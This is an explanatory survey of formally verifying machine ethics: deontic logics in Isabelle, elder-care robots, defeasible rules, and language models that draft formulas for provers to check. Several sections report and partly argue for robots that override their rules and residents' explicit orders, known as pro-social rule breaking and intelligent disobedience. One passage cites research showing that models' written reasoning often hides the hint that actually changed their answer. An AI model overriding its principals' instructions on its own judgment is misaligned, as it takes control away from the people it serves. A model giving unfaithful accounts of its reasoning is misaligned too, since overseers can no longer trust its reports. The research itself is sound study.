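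The proof that jokes are permissible doesn't use Kant's law. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the two results are compatible only because no joke can satisfy the proof's assumptions. In the murderer case, Singh herself notes that the proof doesn't use the common-sense facts, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. It relies instead on the *murderer's* maxim being well-formed and on his presence at the door, which is an odd basis for permission to lie to him.

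None of the eight tests checks whether an ordinary, harmless maxim is permitted, and one that did would probably have exposed the problem. Looking for premises that a proof should need but does not use would have caught the errors in both the Kantian and the Gewirthian proofs. Singh could weaken the definition to require only that C sometimes holds without A and sometimes without G, then use Nitpick to check that the axiom is still consistent.

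Even with that repair, a person would have to choose the maxim. Someone called John Doe could describe his plan as "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money", a maxim that everyone could follow without destroying trust. Singh accepts that deciding which circumstances are morally relevant is an open problem and that her system is not ready for use.

### Letting a machine compare the logics

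Standard deontic logic failed on Peter's data and a dyadic logic did not, so the choice of logic is itself something to test. A robot design from 2011 automates such tests. It starts from the first deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, and combines Mally's principles with seven different logics of "if-then". A supervising module then runs a theorem prover and two countermodel finders on four formulas. The first three should not be provable, and the fourth should be:

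- T1: if A is true, A is obligatory.
- T2: if A is obligatory, A is true.
- T3: if "A or B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory or B is.
- D: if A is obligatory, "not A" is not.

| Logic of "if-then" | T1 | T2 | T3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Intuitionistic logic | Provable | No | No | Provable |
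| Relevance logic R | No | No | No | No |
| RM | No | No | Provable | No |
| RM3 | No | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| KR | No | No | No | Provable |

The first two logics make "ought" equivalent to "is", so a robot that used them would conclude that whatever happened ought to have happened. The prover took several hours to prove this equivalence for Łukasiewicz's logic, with proofs about a hundred lines long. Only KR meets all four criteria.

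The ranking depends on criteria that people chose, though. KR is R with one extra axiom, that a contradiction implies everything. A hospital worried about a contradiction from a single data entry error would want a fifth criterion that rules out this axiom. None of the seven logics would then pass, since R fails D. Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas would drop D, which would let R pass. R and KR are also undecidable, so the supervising module might never return a result on other formulas.

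### Is the formalisation faithful?

A formalisation can go wrong in two places. The definitions in HOL may not match the deontic logic, or the formulas written in that logic may not match the moral theory. A proof can rule out only the first mismatch.

For Åqvist's logic, Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof, which they did by hand, that a formula is valid if and only if its translation into HOL is valid. They acknowledge that such proofs do not guarantee bug-free code. Benzmüller later moved this check into Isabelle for propositional modal logic by defining the logic twice. In the *deep* version, formulas are data, and a separate definition computes whether each one is true. In the *shallow* version, which LogiKEy normally uses, formulas are functions on worlds. Isabelle then proved by induction on the structure of formulas that the two versions always agree. People still have to compare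 the deep version with the textbook, but that is easy because it follows the textbook definition clause by clause.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extended this to logics with "all" and "some". The main obstacle was that a formula's variables can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a model may contain too many individuals to number. They solved this by using Isabelle to prove a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which states that every such model contains a countable part where the same formulas are true.

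Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, report that researchers have proved the faithfulness of many LogiKEy logics on paper, but that proofs inside Isabelle have only begun and so far cover propositional and first-order modal logic. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) also lists such work on monadic second-order logic. The combination of logics that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller built for Gewirth's argument is much more complicated than any of these.

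The second match, between formulas and moral theory, cannot be checked against a formal text because neither Gewirth nor Kant has one. Even a perfectly faithful embedding would leave the formula for the goodness premise just as wrong. Researchers can only derive consequences from the formulas and ask people who know the theory whether those consequences are right, as Singh did with her eight tests.

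Laws have official texts, but these are often deliberately vague. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reports that standard deontic logic could adequately represent Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited AI systems, and that Isabelle's tools reasoned with it correctly. The project instead used Carmo and Jones's logic for duties that arise after a violation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies LogiKEy's logics to the reasoning of language models, where a program must also produce the formulas.

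## The case for flexible reasoning: a telepresence robot in elder care

The Four Steps begin with people choosing an ethical theory. Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist who works on robots for elder care, thinks this leaves out the hardest part, because several principles may apply to the same case and recommend different actions. He would give a robot several ways of reasoning and let it switch between them.

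His example, in the joint paper by Nallur and colleagues, is a telepresence robot that follows an elderly resident around with a camera and microphone so that a relative or caregiver can talk to her from somewhere else. Suppose the caregiver needs to see the resident while she is in her bedroom, where she expects privacy. A program that reasons from duties might keep the camera off, while one that adds up benefits might turn it on.

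### Choosing a method by preference

Nallur's robot would store the preferences of the people affected for each kind of situation. When its ethical reasoning methods disagree, it would follow the one that its immediate stakeholders prefer for that situation. The resident might choose the duty-based method for her bedroom and the benefit-based one for the kitchen. With the HERA library, a person has to make that choice and may be unavailable when the caregiver calls, for example because they are asleep.

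A care-home robot can look up a stored preference at once, whereas a theorem prover might take longer than the caregiver is willing to wait. The robot can also act on that preference when nobody can prove which action is right. Engineers can add a better method later without rebuilding the rest of the system, which matters because people adapt to machines and early choices become hard to reverse. Switching between theories also avoids combining ones that contradict each other, which is why Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are studying Nallur's work.

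The robot could also break a bad rule. People sometimes break a rule at work to help someone, which researchers call pro-social rule breaking. A care worker whose manager has told her never to enter a bedroom uninvited will still go in if she hears a fall. Nallur wants robots to be able to do the same.

Stakeholders' preferences don't settle everything, though. The caregiver and the resident disagree about the camera, so someone has to decide whose preference counts. Nallur reports that, in conversations with medical experts and caregivers, which value should come first depended on measurable features of the case, but the privacy at stake belongs to the residents.

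He also concedes that a mechanism able to ignore one method can ignore all of them. He accepts this in exchange for coming close to human decision-making, and suggests that people decide how much autonomy to give a machine based on how close it comes.

A more restricted design, in which the robot must always act on the verdict of one of its listed methods, would give up less. Any limit on single decisions that holds under every method would still hold when the robot switches between them. If no method ever allows a stranger to see the camera picture, the robot never does either, and a model checker could confirm this. Limits that span several decisions can fail, however. Suppose the robot makes promises and always keeps them under the duty-based method, and never makes any under the benefit-based method. It never breaks a promise under either method alone, but if it switches between them,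 it can promise the resident privacy at ten o'clock and turn the camera on at midnight.

### A robot outside the bathroom door

Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment*, built a simulated robot that can break rules. Its task is monitoring, not telepresence, and it does not use stakeholder preferences to choose between methods. The robot follows an elderly resident who lives alone and records her daily activities, which may reveal cognitive problems. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom and then stays there for a long time. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charging station.

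The program checks each action against three rules, one of which is to obey an order to stay out of a room. It also scores the action for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. An evaluator then decides whether to override the rules. It uses priorities set by the designers (9 for wellbeing and 3 for each of the others) and a collection of cases with expert opinions on what the robot may do. The program finds the three most similar cases and gives more weight to the closer ones. An experienced care practitioner validated the collection.

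Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always follows the rules and one that maximises total utility. In their simulation, the resident's visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and each step represents 30 seconds.

| Situation | Rule-follower | Utility maximiser | Rule-bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
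| She never comes out | Stays out | Enters at step 271 | Enters at step 43 |
| She comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Enters at step 43 |
| She has had emergencies there before | Stays out | Enters at step 82 | Enters at step 23 |

If the resident has collapsed, the rule-bender is clearly the best of the three, since the utility maximiser takes over two hours to check on her and the rule-follower never does. (According to the printed description of the last row, the resident leaves after 10 minutes, but the utility maximiser enters about 40 minutes into the run, so she must have stayed longer.) In a fifth test, with the battery nearly empty, the utility maximiser left immediately to charge, while the rule-bender stayed near the resident for as long as it could.

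Ramanayake and Nallur count the third row as a failure, because the robot intruded on a woman who was fine. But at step 43 the robot has the same information in the second and third rows, so no method of reasoning could make it enter in one and stay out in the other. It would do better with a fourth action, such as calling through the door to ask whether she is all right.

The rule-follower is also a weak baseline. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave it incomplete rules, because real rule sets are incomplete too. Adding a rule to go in after 15 minutes would have made it behave much like the rule-bender in the first three rows. The rule-bender's advantage is that nobody has to think of that exact rule in advance, although someone has to supply cases that are similar enough. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related approach for care homes,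 called intelligent disobedience, in which a robot deliberates about decisions that may have ethical consequences.

### The camera rules in defeasible logic

A program can also handle exceptions by proof. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, added an "ought" operator to an existing defeasible logic and implemented it in Prolog. The logic has four main parts:

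- A *strict rule* has no exceptions.
- A *defeasible rule* holds unless something defeats it. All rules about what someone ought to do are of this kind.
- A *defeater* can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- The *superiority relation* states which of two conflicting rules wins.

The camera case might look like this, with `->` for a strict rule and `=>` for a defeasible one:

```
s1: in_bedroom      -> in_private_room
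r1: caregiver_asks  => ought(camera_on)
r2: in_private_room => ought(not camera_on)
r3: fall_alarm      => ought(camera_on)

r3 > r2 > r1
```

To prove an "ought" from these rules, the program needs a supporting rule whose conditions hold. Every opposing rule must either have a condition that the program can show to be unprovable or be overridden by a stronger supporting rule.

Suppose the caregiver asks to see the resident in her bedroom and there is no alarm. Rule r1 supports turning the camera on, and r2 supports keeping it off. Since r2 is stronger and no other active rule opposes it, the camera ought to be off. If the fall alarm sounds, r3 defeats r2 and the camera ought to be on. In standard deontic logic, r1 and r2 alone would have produced a contradiction. If the designers had not ranked r1 against r2, then with no alarm the program could prove neither duty, and the designers would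 have to decide what the robot does in that case.

Designers can add exceptions without rewriting the original rules, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo consider the main attraction. The designers still have to check what the exceptions imply. Suppose the resident agrees to appear on camera in her bedroom, and the designers add a defeater, stronger than r2, that removes the duty to keep the camera off. When the caregiver asks, r1 still doesn't apply, because r2 opposes it and only a stronger rule in favour of turning the camera on can defeat r2. The robot then has no duty either way, so if it leaves the camera off by default, the camera will stay off despite her consent.

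Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue informally that the logic never makes an action both obligatory and forbidden, and leave a formal proof for later. The proof is short if all the duties come from rules. Suppose the program could prove both that the camera ought to be on and that it ought to be off. Every active rule for "on" would then lose to a stronger active rule for "off", which would lose to a still stronger rule for "on", and so on. Because the set of rules is finite, this chain would eventually return to an earlier rule, making the ranking circular, which the logic forbids.

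The argument fails if someone enters a duty as a fact, because the printed conditions cover only opposing rules, not opposing facts. If "the robot ought to turn the camera on" were a fact, the program could derive both it and the opposite conclusion from r2. Dennis and Perea del Olmo avoid this by writing even unconditional duties as rules.

One of the paper's examples shows that results can still depart from the definitions. Mrs A., who is 88, has severe anaemia and refuses treatment, but the anaemia may have affected her judgement. The program recommends that the doctor obtain her consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. In a second version, where she has refused through a living will, it recommends nothing. But under the printed definitions, her refusal is a fact in both versions, and the rule against treating someone who refuses is stronger than the duty to treat,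 so in the first version only the duty to consult her next of kin should remain. The rules could instead record that she said no, and derive a valid refusal unless she lacks capacity.

The program also handles plans poorly. It does not put obtaining consent before the examination, and it cannot derive a duty to take the means to an end. If the robot ought to let the caregiver check on the resident, and turning on the camera would achieve this, the program still cannot conclude that the robot ought to turn it on. Dennis and Perea del Olmo would like the logic to allow that inference, but the inference would need limits, since breaking down the bedroom door would also let someone check on her.

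A second program can therefore check derivations in defeasible logic, but it needs the complete set of rules to confirm that no stronger rule opposes the conclusion. New facts can also overturn a conclusion, and the logic includes only the exceptions that someone wrote. Without exception r3, the robot would correctly derive from its rules that it should keep the camera off, even while the resident lay injured on the floor.

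### When the reports conflict

The exception for falls works only if the robot can detect that the resident has fallen, and a wristband and a floor sensor may give conflicting readings. In their work on argument adjudication, Bringsjord and colleagues describe a program that weighs conflicting reports before it applies an ethical principle.

Their example is a military squad that suspects terrorists are using an old hospital and wants to know whether it may destroy the building. The program applies the doctrine of double effect, and the only condition in dispute is whether the benefits sufficiently outweigh the harms. After each report, the program grades its belief that this condition fails, from 1 (at least one source believes it) to 4 (every source does). At level 3, it is more reasonable to believe that the condition fails than that it holds.

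| Report | Is the benefit condition met? | Belief that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person both inside and not inside | No judgement | 2 |
| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| The repaired drone finds that they are civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

The program ends at level 3 and does not approve the attack. The faulty drone's contradiction occurs only within a statement about what the drone believes, so it does not let the program prove everything. The prover took 2.87 to 3.82 seconds to process each report.

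Bringsjord and colleagues explain that one view is more reasonable than another if more sources hold it. Their formal definition is weaker, requiring only that for every source that holds the second view, some source holds the first, so a single drone could match any number of radars.

Another problem with counting sources is that the program reaches the right answer partly because one source was wrong about the building. The high-altitude drone counts against the attack because it detected nobody, but the radar and the repaired drone both found people inside. Without the high-altitude drone's mistaken report, the other two sources would be tied.

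A checker can still confirm every step, including steps that are not deductive. But Bringsjord and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask whether a calculus like theirs is sound in the usual way, because its inference rules alone give words like "believes" their meaning. A correct derivation therefore shows that the program followed its procedure for weighing reports, but not that the reports entail the verdict. Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented only part of the reasoning, and they assumed that other software could turn sensor readings into formulas.

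### Planning when theories and outcomes are uncertain

Even if the robot knows what has happened, it may not know how its actions will turn out or which moral theory should guide it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) deals with both kinds of uncertainty. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it.

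In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin now, the probability is 0.6 that both he and Carla survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. Hal should therefore steal under a utilitarian theory, but wait under one that forbids theft.

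The planner checks every possible outcome of each plan against each theory. An outcome is objectionable under a theory if another plan could have led to a better one and also had better prospects at the start, so bad luck alone is not grounds for objection. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that its outcome is objectionable. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total. People can also rank the theories, in which case objections under a lower-ranked theory don't count against a plan that is preferred under a higher-ranked one.

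With the two theories ranked equally, the simple version gives these scores:

| Plan | Utilitarian objection | Objection to theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the delivery | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.76 | 0.4 | 1.16 |

The planner would have Hal wait, although he would probably die. The score measures how likely an objection is, not how much is at stake, so the totals would be the same if each death counted as −0.01. The printed formula also differs from the description of the score, because it multiplies each probability by the number of attacking arguments. Under that formula, a modeller could change a plan's score by splitting one outcome of a rival plan into two.

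Kolker and colleagues tested a larger version with ten-minute steps, a risk of arrest and the option of leaving money for Carla:

| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally, with an equal ban on theft | Steal | 0.237 |

Adding the ban on theft did not change the plan here, probably because Hal often dies or is caught before he can take the insulin, so the ban is broken less often. A plan can score 0 and still harm someone. When Carla's welfare ranks first, waiting scores 0 even though Hal is very likely to die, because objections based on his theory no longer count.

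The planner is meant to find the plan with the lowest score in the model, and anyone can trace the objections behind its choice. Kolker and colleagues describe and test the algorithm but do not prove it correct. The planner's choice depends on the probabilities people supply and on the assumption that moral worth adds up over time. When theories of equal rank conflict, the chosen plan may violate one of them, so a proof that the algorithm is correct would not show that its plan is permissible under every theory.

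The tests took less than a tenth of a second each, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the planner's time and memory needs to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A care home could use it to compare a few camera policies before the robot arrives, when there is time to run the calculation.

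## Language models that draft the rules and provers that check them

Specialists wrote the camera rules, the smart home's mechanisms and the Isabelle axioms by hand. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can draft such formulas from ordinary English in seconds. It can also answer a moral question without formulas and give reasons for its answer. Researchers have combined these abilities with a theorem prover, so that the model writes the reasons and translates them into logic, and the prover checks whether the verdict follows from them.

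### Reasons that no rule constrains

A proof checker accepts a line only if an inference rule produces it from earlier lines. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one and repeats. If it has just written that Mrs Hale is allergic to ibuprofen and that the robot must not give patients drugs they are allergic to, it is very unlikely to continue "so the robot may give her ibuprofen", but no rule excludes that sentence. Like an ad hoc reasoner, the model can therefore draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, although no programmer wrote its procedure by hand.

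The written reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hint appeared in the model's written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. These were not moral questions, but a model could similarly adopt a user's opinion about euthanasia and then justify it by appealing to autonomy, without mentioning the user's influence.

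A prover checks only the text the model writes, so it cannot show how the model reached its answer. This matters less if the text contains a real proof, because a verdict that follows from true premises is true however the model reached it.

### A patient with a fever

The combined method repeats four steps:

1. The model explains a verdict in ordinary sentences.
2. It translates the sentences and the verdict into logic, which researchers call autoformalization.
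3. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the verdict from the other formulas.
4. If the prover finds one, the explanation passes. If not, the system tells the model where the proof failed, the model revises its explanation, and the cycle starts again.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* includes a medical case in which a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two principles apply, respect for autonomy and the promotion of wellbeing, and the verdict is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that the benefit is a reason to treat. The refusal would normally be a reason not to, but the patient is not competent, so the refusal is not an autonomous decision and does not count against treatment.

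The verdict does not follow from this explanation, though most readers would accept the argument. The explanation establishes that there is a reason to treat and no remaining reason against, but it lacks a premise that anyone has a duty to act on such a reason. When the proof failed, OpenAI's GPT-4o added the premise that if a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence. In Carmo and Jones's deontic logic, this became O(treat | the refusal is not autonomous). Since the refusal was not autonomous, the duty to treat followed, and the proof succeeded.

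The new premise is doubtful. Suppose the patient, while well, had signed a living will refusing this treatment. The feverish refusal would still not be autonomous, so the premise would still require treatment, overriding the only decision the patient made competently. The fever might also pass by evening, in time for the doctor to ask again. The prover detects neither problem, because it only tests what follows from the premise.

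The premise also makes most of the explanation unnecessary, because the premise and the fact about the refusal are enough to prove the verdict without either principle. A premise like this is always available, since "given these facts, this verdict" completes any proof. If the model had started from the opposite verdict, it could have added that a refusal takes precedence even when the patient is confused, and the prover would have accepted that too. The method is still useful because the failed proof exposed an unstated rule about incompetent patients in the explanation, which a doctor can now dispute.

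### Logic-Explainer and the crushed frog

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) applied an early version of the method to ethics in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. Dennis, who worked on the smart home, co-wrote the paper. The paper's program, Logic-Explainer, receives a short description of something wrong, such as "I crushed the frog", and has to identify which moral norm it violates, such as care, fairness or authority.

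The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, proposed a norm, wrote an explanation and translated it into Prolog clauses. If a solver could derive a violation of the proposed norm from those clauses, the explanation counted as valid. Otherwise, the program kept only the sentences the solver had used, prompted the model for missing premises and let it revise the norm. The model had access to its proposed norm while generating those premises, which makes it more likely to generate premises that fit the norm.

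Quan and colleagues tested the program on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The last two columns give a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong norms and missed ones.

| | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Norm score, easy | Norm score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
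| Logic-Explainer, no revisions | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| People | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The solver raised the share of valid explanations by more than 40 percentage points compared with chain of thought, while the norm score rose by less than 5. The model still often gave a valid explanation for the wrong norm. People who examined a sample of the invalid explanations judged that about 82 per cent only lacked a plausible premise.

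One published case shows how the program fills a gap. The model proposed that the statement "I left from the prison without checking out" violates the norm of authority. Its first explanation described prison as an institution of authority and checking out as a safety procedure, and the solver found no proof. The revised explanation added that leaving a prison without permission can be a form of disobedience towards the guards, and the solver then found a proof. But the statement does not mention permission, and the speaker could be a visitor who forgot to sign out at the desk, which is hardly disobedience.

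Another weakness was that the solver treated two different terms as the same if their similarity score was high enough. In the frog case, it derived that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. It then matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" because their similarity was 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5, and physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The verdict is right, but by the same steps, a vet who compresses a dog's chest to restart its heart would also violate that norm. One term does not entail another just because they are similar, so these derivations fall short of theorem-proved reasoning.

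### Translating more faithfully

The group's later systems use Isabelle, which does not accept one word in place of another because they are similar. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, concentrated on the translation. Their system makes several changes:

- The model analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it, to establish who does what to whom.
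- It compares "all" and "some" in its formulas with general knowledge, so that it does not declare all animals to be mammals.
- It corrects syntax errors that Isabelle reports, in up to five rounds.
- Isabelle checks the premises for contradictions by trying to prove "False" from them. If it succeeds, the model has to change them.
- If Isabelle finds no proof of the conclusion, the model sketches one in small steps. Isabelle tries each step, which shows the model exactly where the argument fails.

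The tests covered general inference, not ethics. They used 100 problems from each of three collections: e-SNLI, which describes everyday scenes, and QASC and WorldTree, which contain science questions. The table gives the share of explanations that passed within ten revisions, first for the group's previous system, Explanation-Refiner, and then for the new one.

| Model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
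|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 89% | 26% → 79% | 13% → 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 77% | 20% → 71% | 4% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% → 78% | 18% → 68% | 15% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% → 95% | 38% → 90% | 31% → 73% |

GPT-4o's result on WorldTree fell from 56 to 17 per cent when the feedback showed only that a proof had failed, and not where.

But a higher pass rate does not always mean better translations. When Quan and colleagues removed the check on "all" and "some", DeepSeek-V3's pass rate on QASC rose from 90 to 93 per cent, but people who examined a sample of the translations found that the rate of such errors had also risen, by 10 percentage points. Isabelle cannot detect these errors, and an overstated premise can make a proof easier to find. In the hospital, a model might translate "some refusals are not autonomous" as "all refusals are not autonomous". Combined with GPT-4o's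 premise about the feverish patient, this would prove that staff ought to treat everyone who refuses life-saving treatment.

The team measured faithfulness by turning the formulas back into English with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. The average similarity on e-SNLI rose from 0.67 to 0.79. This is a sensible rough check, but one small word can change a sentence's meaning while leaving it very similar overall.

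### The same cases in four logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* extends the 2025 system to test whether the choice of logic matters. It compares first-order logic with standard deontic logic, Åqvist's dyadic logic, and Carmo and Jones's logic, all defined in Isabelle with the LogiKEy method. Of the 103 test cases, 47 concern bioethics, including 13 on euthanasia, and the rest cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and notions such as necessity and permission. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 had up to three revisions for each case.

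GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, where it produced a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67 per cent) and needed the fewest revisions. Both models struggled with first-order logic, although they made fewer syntax errors in it and got their best results on common sense with it. The deontic logics did better on default assumptions, permissions and bioethics.

Part of the reason is that first-order logic has no built-in notion of duty. To get from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it", someone has to add a rule connecting the two, which standard deontic logic already contains. The fever case needed more structure. In three of the logics, "is a reason for" was a symbol with no built-in connection to duty, and none of the three yielded a valid explanation. Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded because the model could write each reason as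 a conditional obligation.

These figures count proofs, so 77.67 per cent is not the share of good moral arguments. The paper makes no claim about which moral verdicts are right, and it did not assess whether people would find the added premises natural. The doubtful premise about the feverish patient therefore counts as a success. Standard deontic logic also still has difficulty with broken duties, despite the high score. The rules about Jones's surgery would fail the system's test for contradictions, and the model would then have to alter one of them, possibly the one the hospital cares about most.

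Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may translate more accurately, but someone would still have to judge the premises they add.

### Scoring a translation without an answer key

Suppose a hospital has the rule "Do not give this drug unless a doctor has approved it". A model might translate it in any of these ways:

1. If no doctor has approved the drug, giving it is forbidden.
2. Either a doctor has approved the drug or giving it is forbidden.
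3. Giving the drug is forbidden if and only if no doctor has approved it.

The first two are logically equivalent, so a scorer that compared each answer with a single stored formula would wrongly reject one of them. The third goes further than the rule, because it implies that a doctor's approval is enough to make the drug permissible, even for a patient who turns out to be allergic to it. Isabelle would accept all three as well-formed, and it could prove more from the third.

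An expert could settle each case, but this takes a lot of expert time. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, add that writing the reference answer may require solving the task. They therefore break the question into smaller ones that need no reference answer: whether the symbols stand for what the source is about, whether each formula matches its sentence, whether every claim in the source appears, and whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. The prover checks syntax and types, a language model judges most of the rest, and any failure triggers a revision.

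On e-SNLI, the prover accepted 99.7 per cent of the final translations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model that wrote the translations, also judged whether they were faithful to the source, and only 63.3 per cent passed both checks. That figure is rough, because the model's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators only about 70 per cent of the time on this collection. In the sample that people checked, 52 per cent of the final translations were correct. In this test, the prover's acceptance was very weak evidence that a translation was right.

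Some of the errors are hard to notice because they are plausible. In one e-SNLI problem, a revision added the premise that someone in the scene is human, which the source had not stated, and the judge did not flag it. That addition was probably harmless, but "the patient has no living will" is an equally ordinary assumption, and adding it to the fever case could reverse the right answer.

Adding another imperfect check can even increase the number of errors. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on this effect. Let *w* be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong translation that passes every check, and *c* the share for which it returns a correct one that does. A new check wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of those correct translations and misses a fraction *m* of the wrong ones. If the candidate translations stay the same, the new share of wrong translations that pass, *w*′, satisfies

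m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f

The share can rise because the new check may reject a correct translation and send it back for revision, and a later, wrong version may then pass. For example, if *w* is 10 per cent, *c* is 60 per cent, *f* is 20 per cent and *m* is 30 per cent, the new share of wrong translations could be as low as 3 per cent or as high as 22 per cent. The theorem rules out a rise only if the check never rejects a correct translation.

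In the sample of e-SNLI problems that people checked, revision corrected 16 per cent of the translations but spoiled 8 per cent. Removing the judge that compares each formula with its sentence raised the share of wrong translations that passed from 10.7 to 28.0 per cent, while removing the judge that looks for missing claims made almost no difference. A hospital that wanted to use such a system would have to measure each judge's error rates on the hospital's own rules, because those rates varied widely between collections.

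### When proofs become cheap

Many of the systems in earlier sections relied on testing or exhaustive search partly because proofs took so much expert labour. The amount of labour needed is falling. *IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between a language model and Isabelle. The model writes the proof, Isabelle's search tool Sledgehammer tries to repair the steps that fail, and the model gets back whatever remains unsolved. The latest version also uses Nitpick to find steps that are false, so the model doesn't waste time trying to prove them.

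They applied the tool to a model of Bitcoin, whose participants have to agree on a single chain of transaction records even though some may be dishonest. The theorem is that the longest chains all share the same records up to a certain depth, and its proof is 395 lines long.

Jones and Knottenbelt themselves supplied the theorem, the definitions and the assumptions. One assumption is that honest participants control most of the computing power. Dishonest participants gained that majority in real attacks on Ethereum Classic, Bitcoin Gold and Vertcoin, causing losses of more than $30 million. The theorem does not cover such attacks, however fast the prover, because they violate this assumption.

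OpenAI's work in mathematics suggests how far the cost of finding proofs has fallen. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described its attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it was hard to establish whether the attempts were correct without expert review. In August, the company released solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. All ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, as Quartz (2026) reported. Blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would take roughly $2,000 of computation at its normal prices. That figure excludes the time of staff, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people helped to prepare the manuscripts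 and formalize the proofs.

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that covered about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI selected the figures and the problems, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody had independently verified the claims.

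Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof contained a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Even a model capable of research mathematics can therefore write an argument with an invalid step. Proof checkers are good at catching sign errors, which is a strong reason to formalize the remaining results.

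Ethics would benefit less from the same methods. Mathematicians largely agree on what a prime number is, so a proof assistant's library can contain a definition that everyone uses. Doctors and philosophers have no shared definition of an autonomous refusal, and much of their disagreement is about what it should be. Isabelle could already check Gewirth's argument in under a second, even though its premise about goodness was badly wrong. The smart home's reasoning was also correct, and a better prover would only have confirmed faster that the house should not evacuate.

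For a small set of ethical rules, most of the effort probably now goes into stating the right premises and translating them faithfully. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from mathematics, Bitcoin and everyday inference, and none of these studies measured how long people spent on each part of an ethical project. Proof search can also be too slow for some uses. A three-hour computation is acceptable before a hospital installs a robot but useless when a patient is waiting for an answer.

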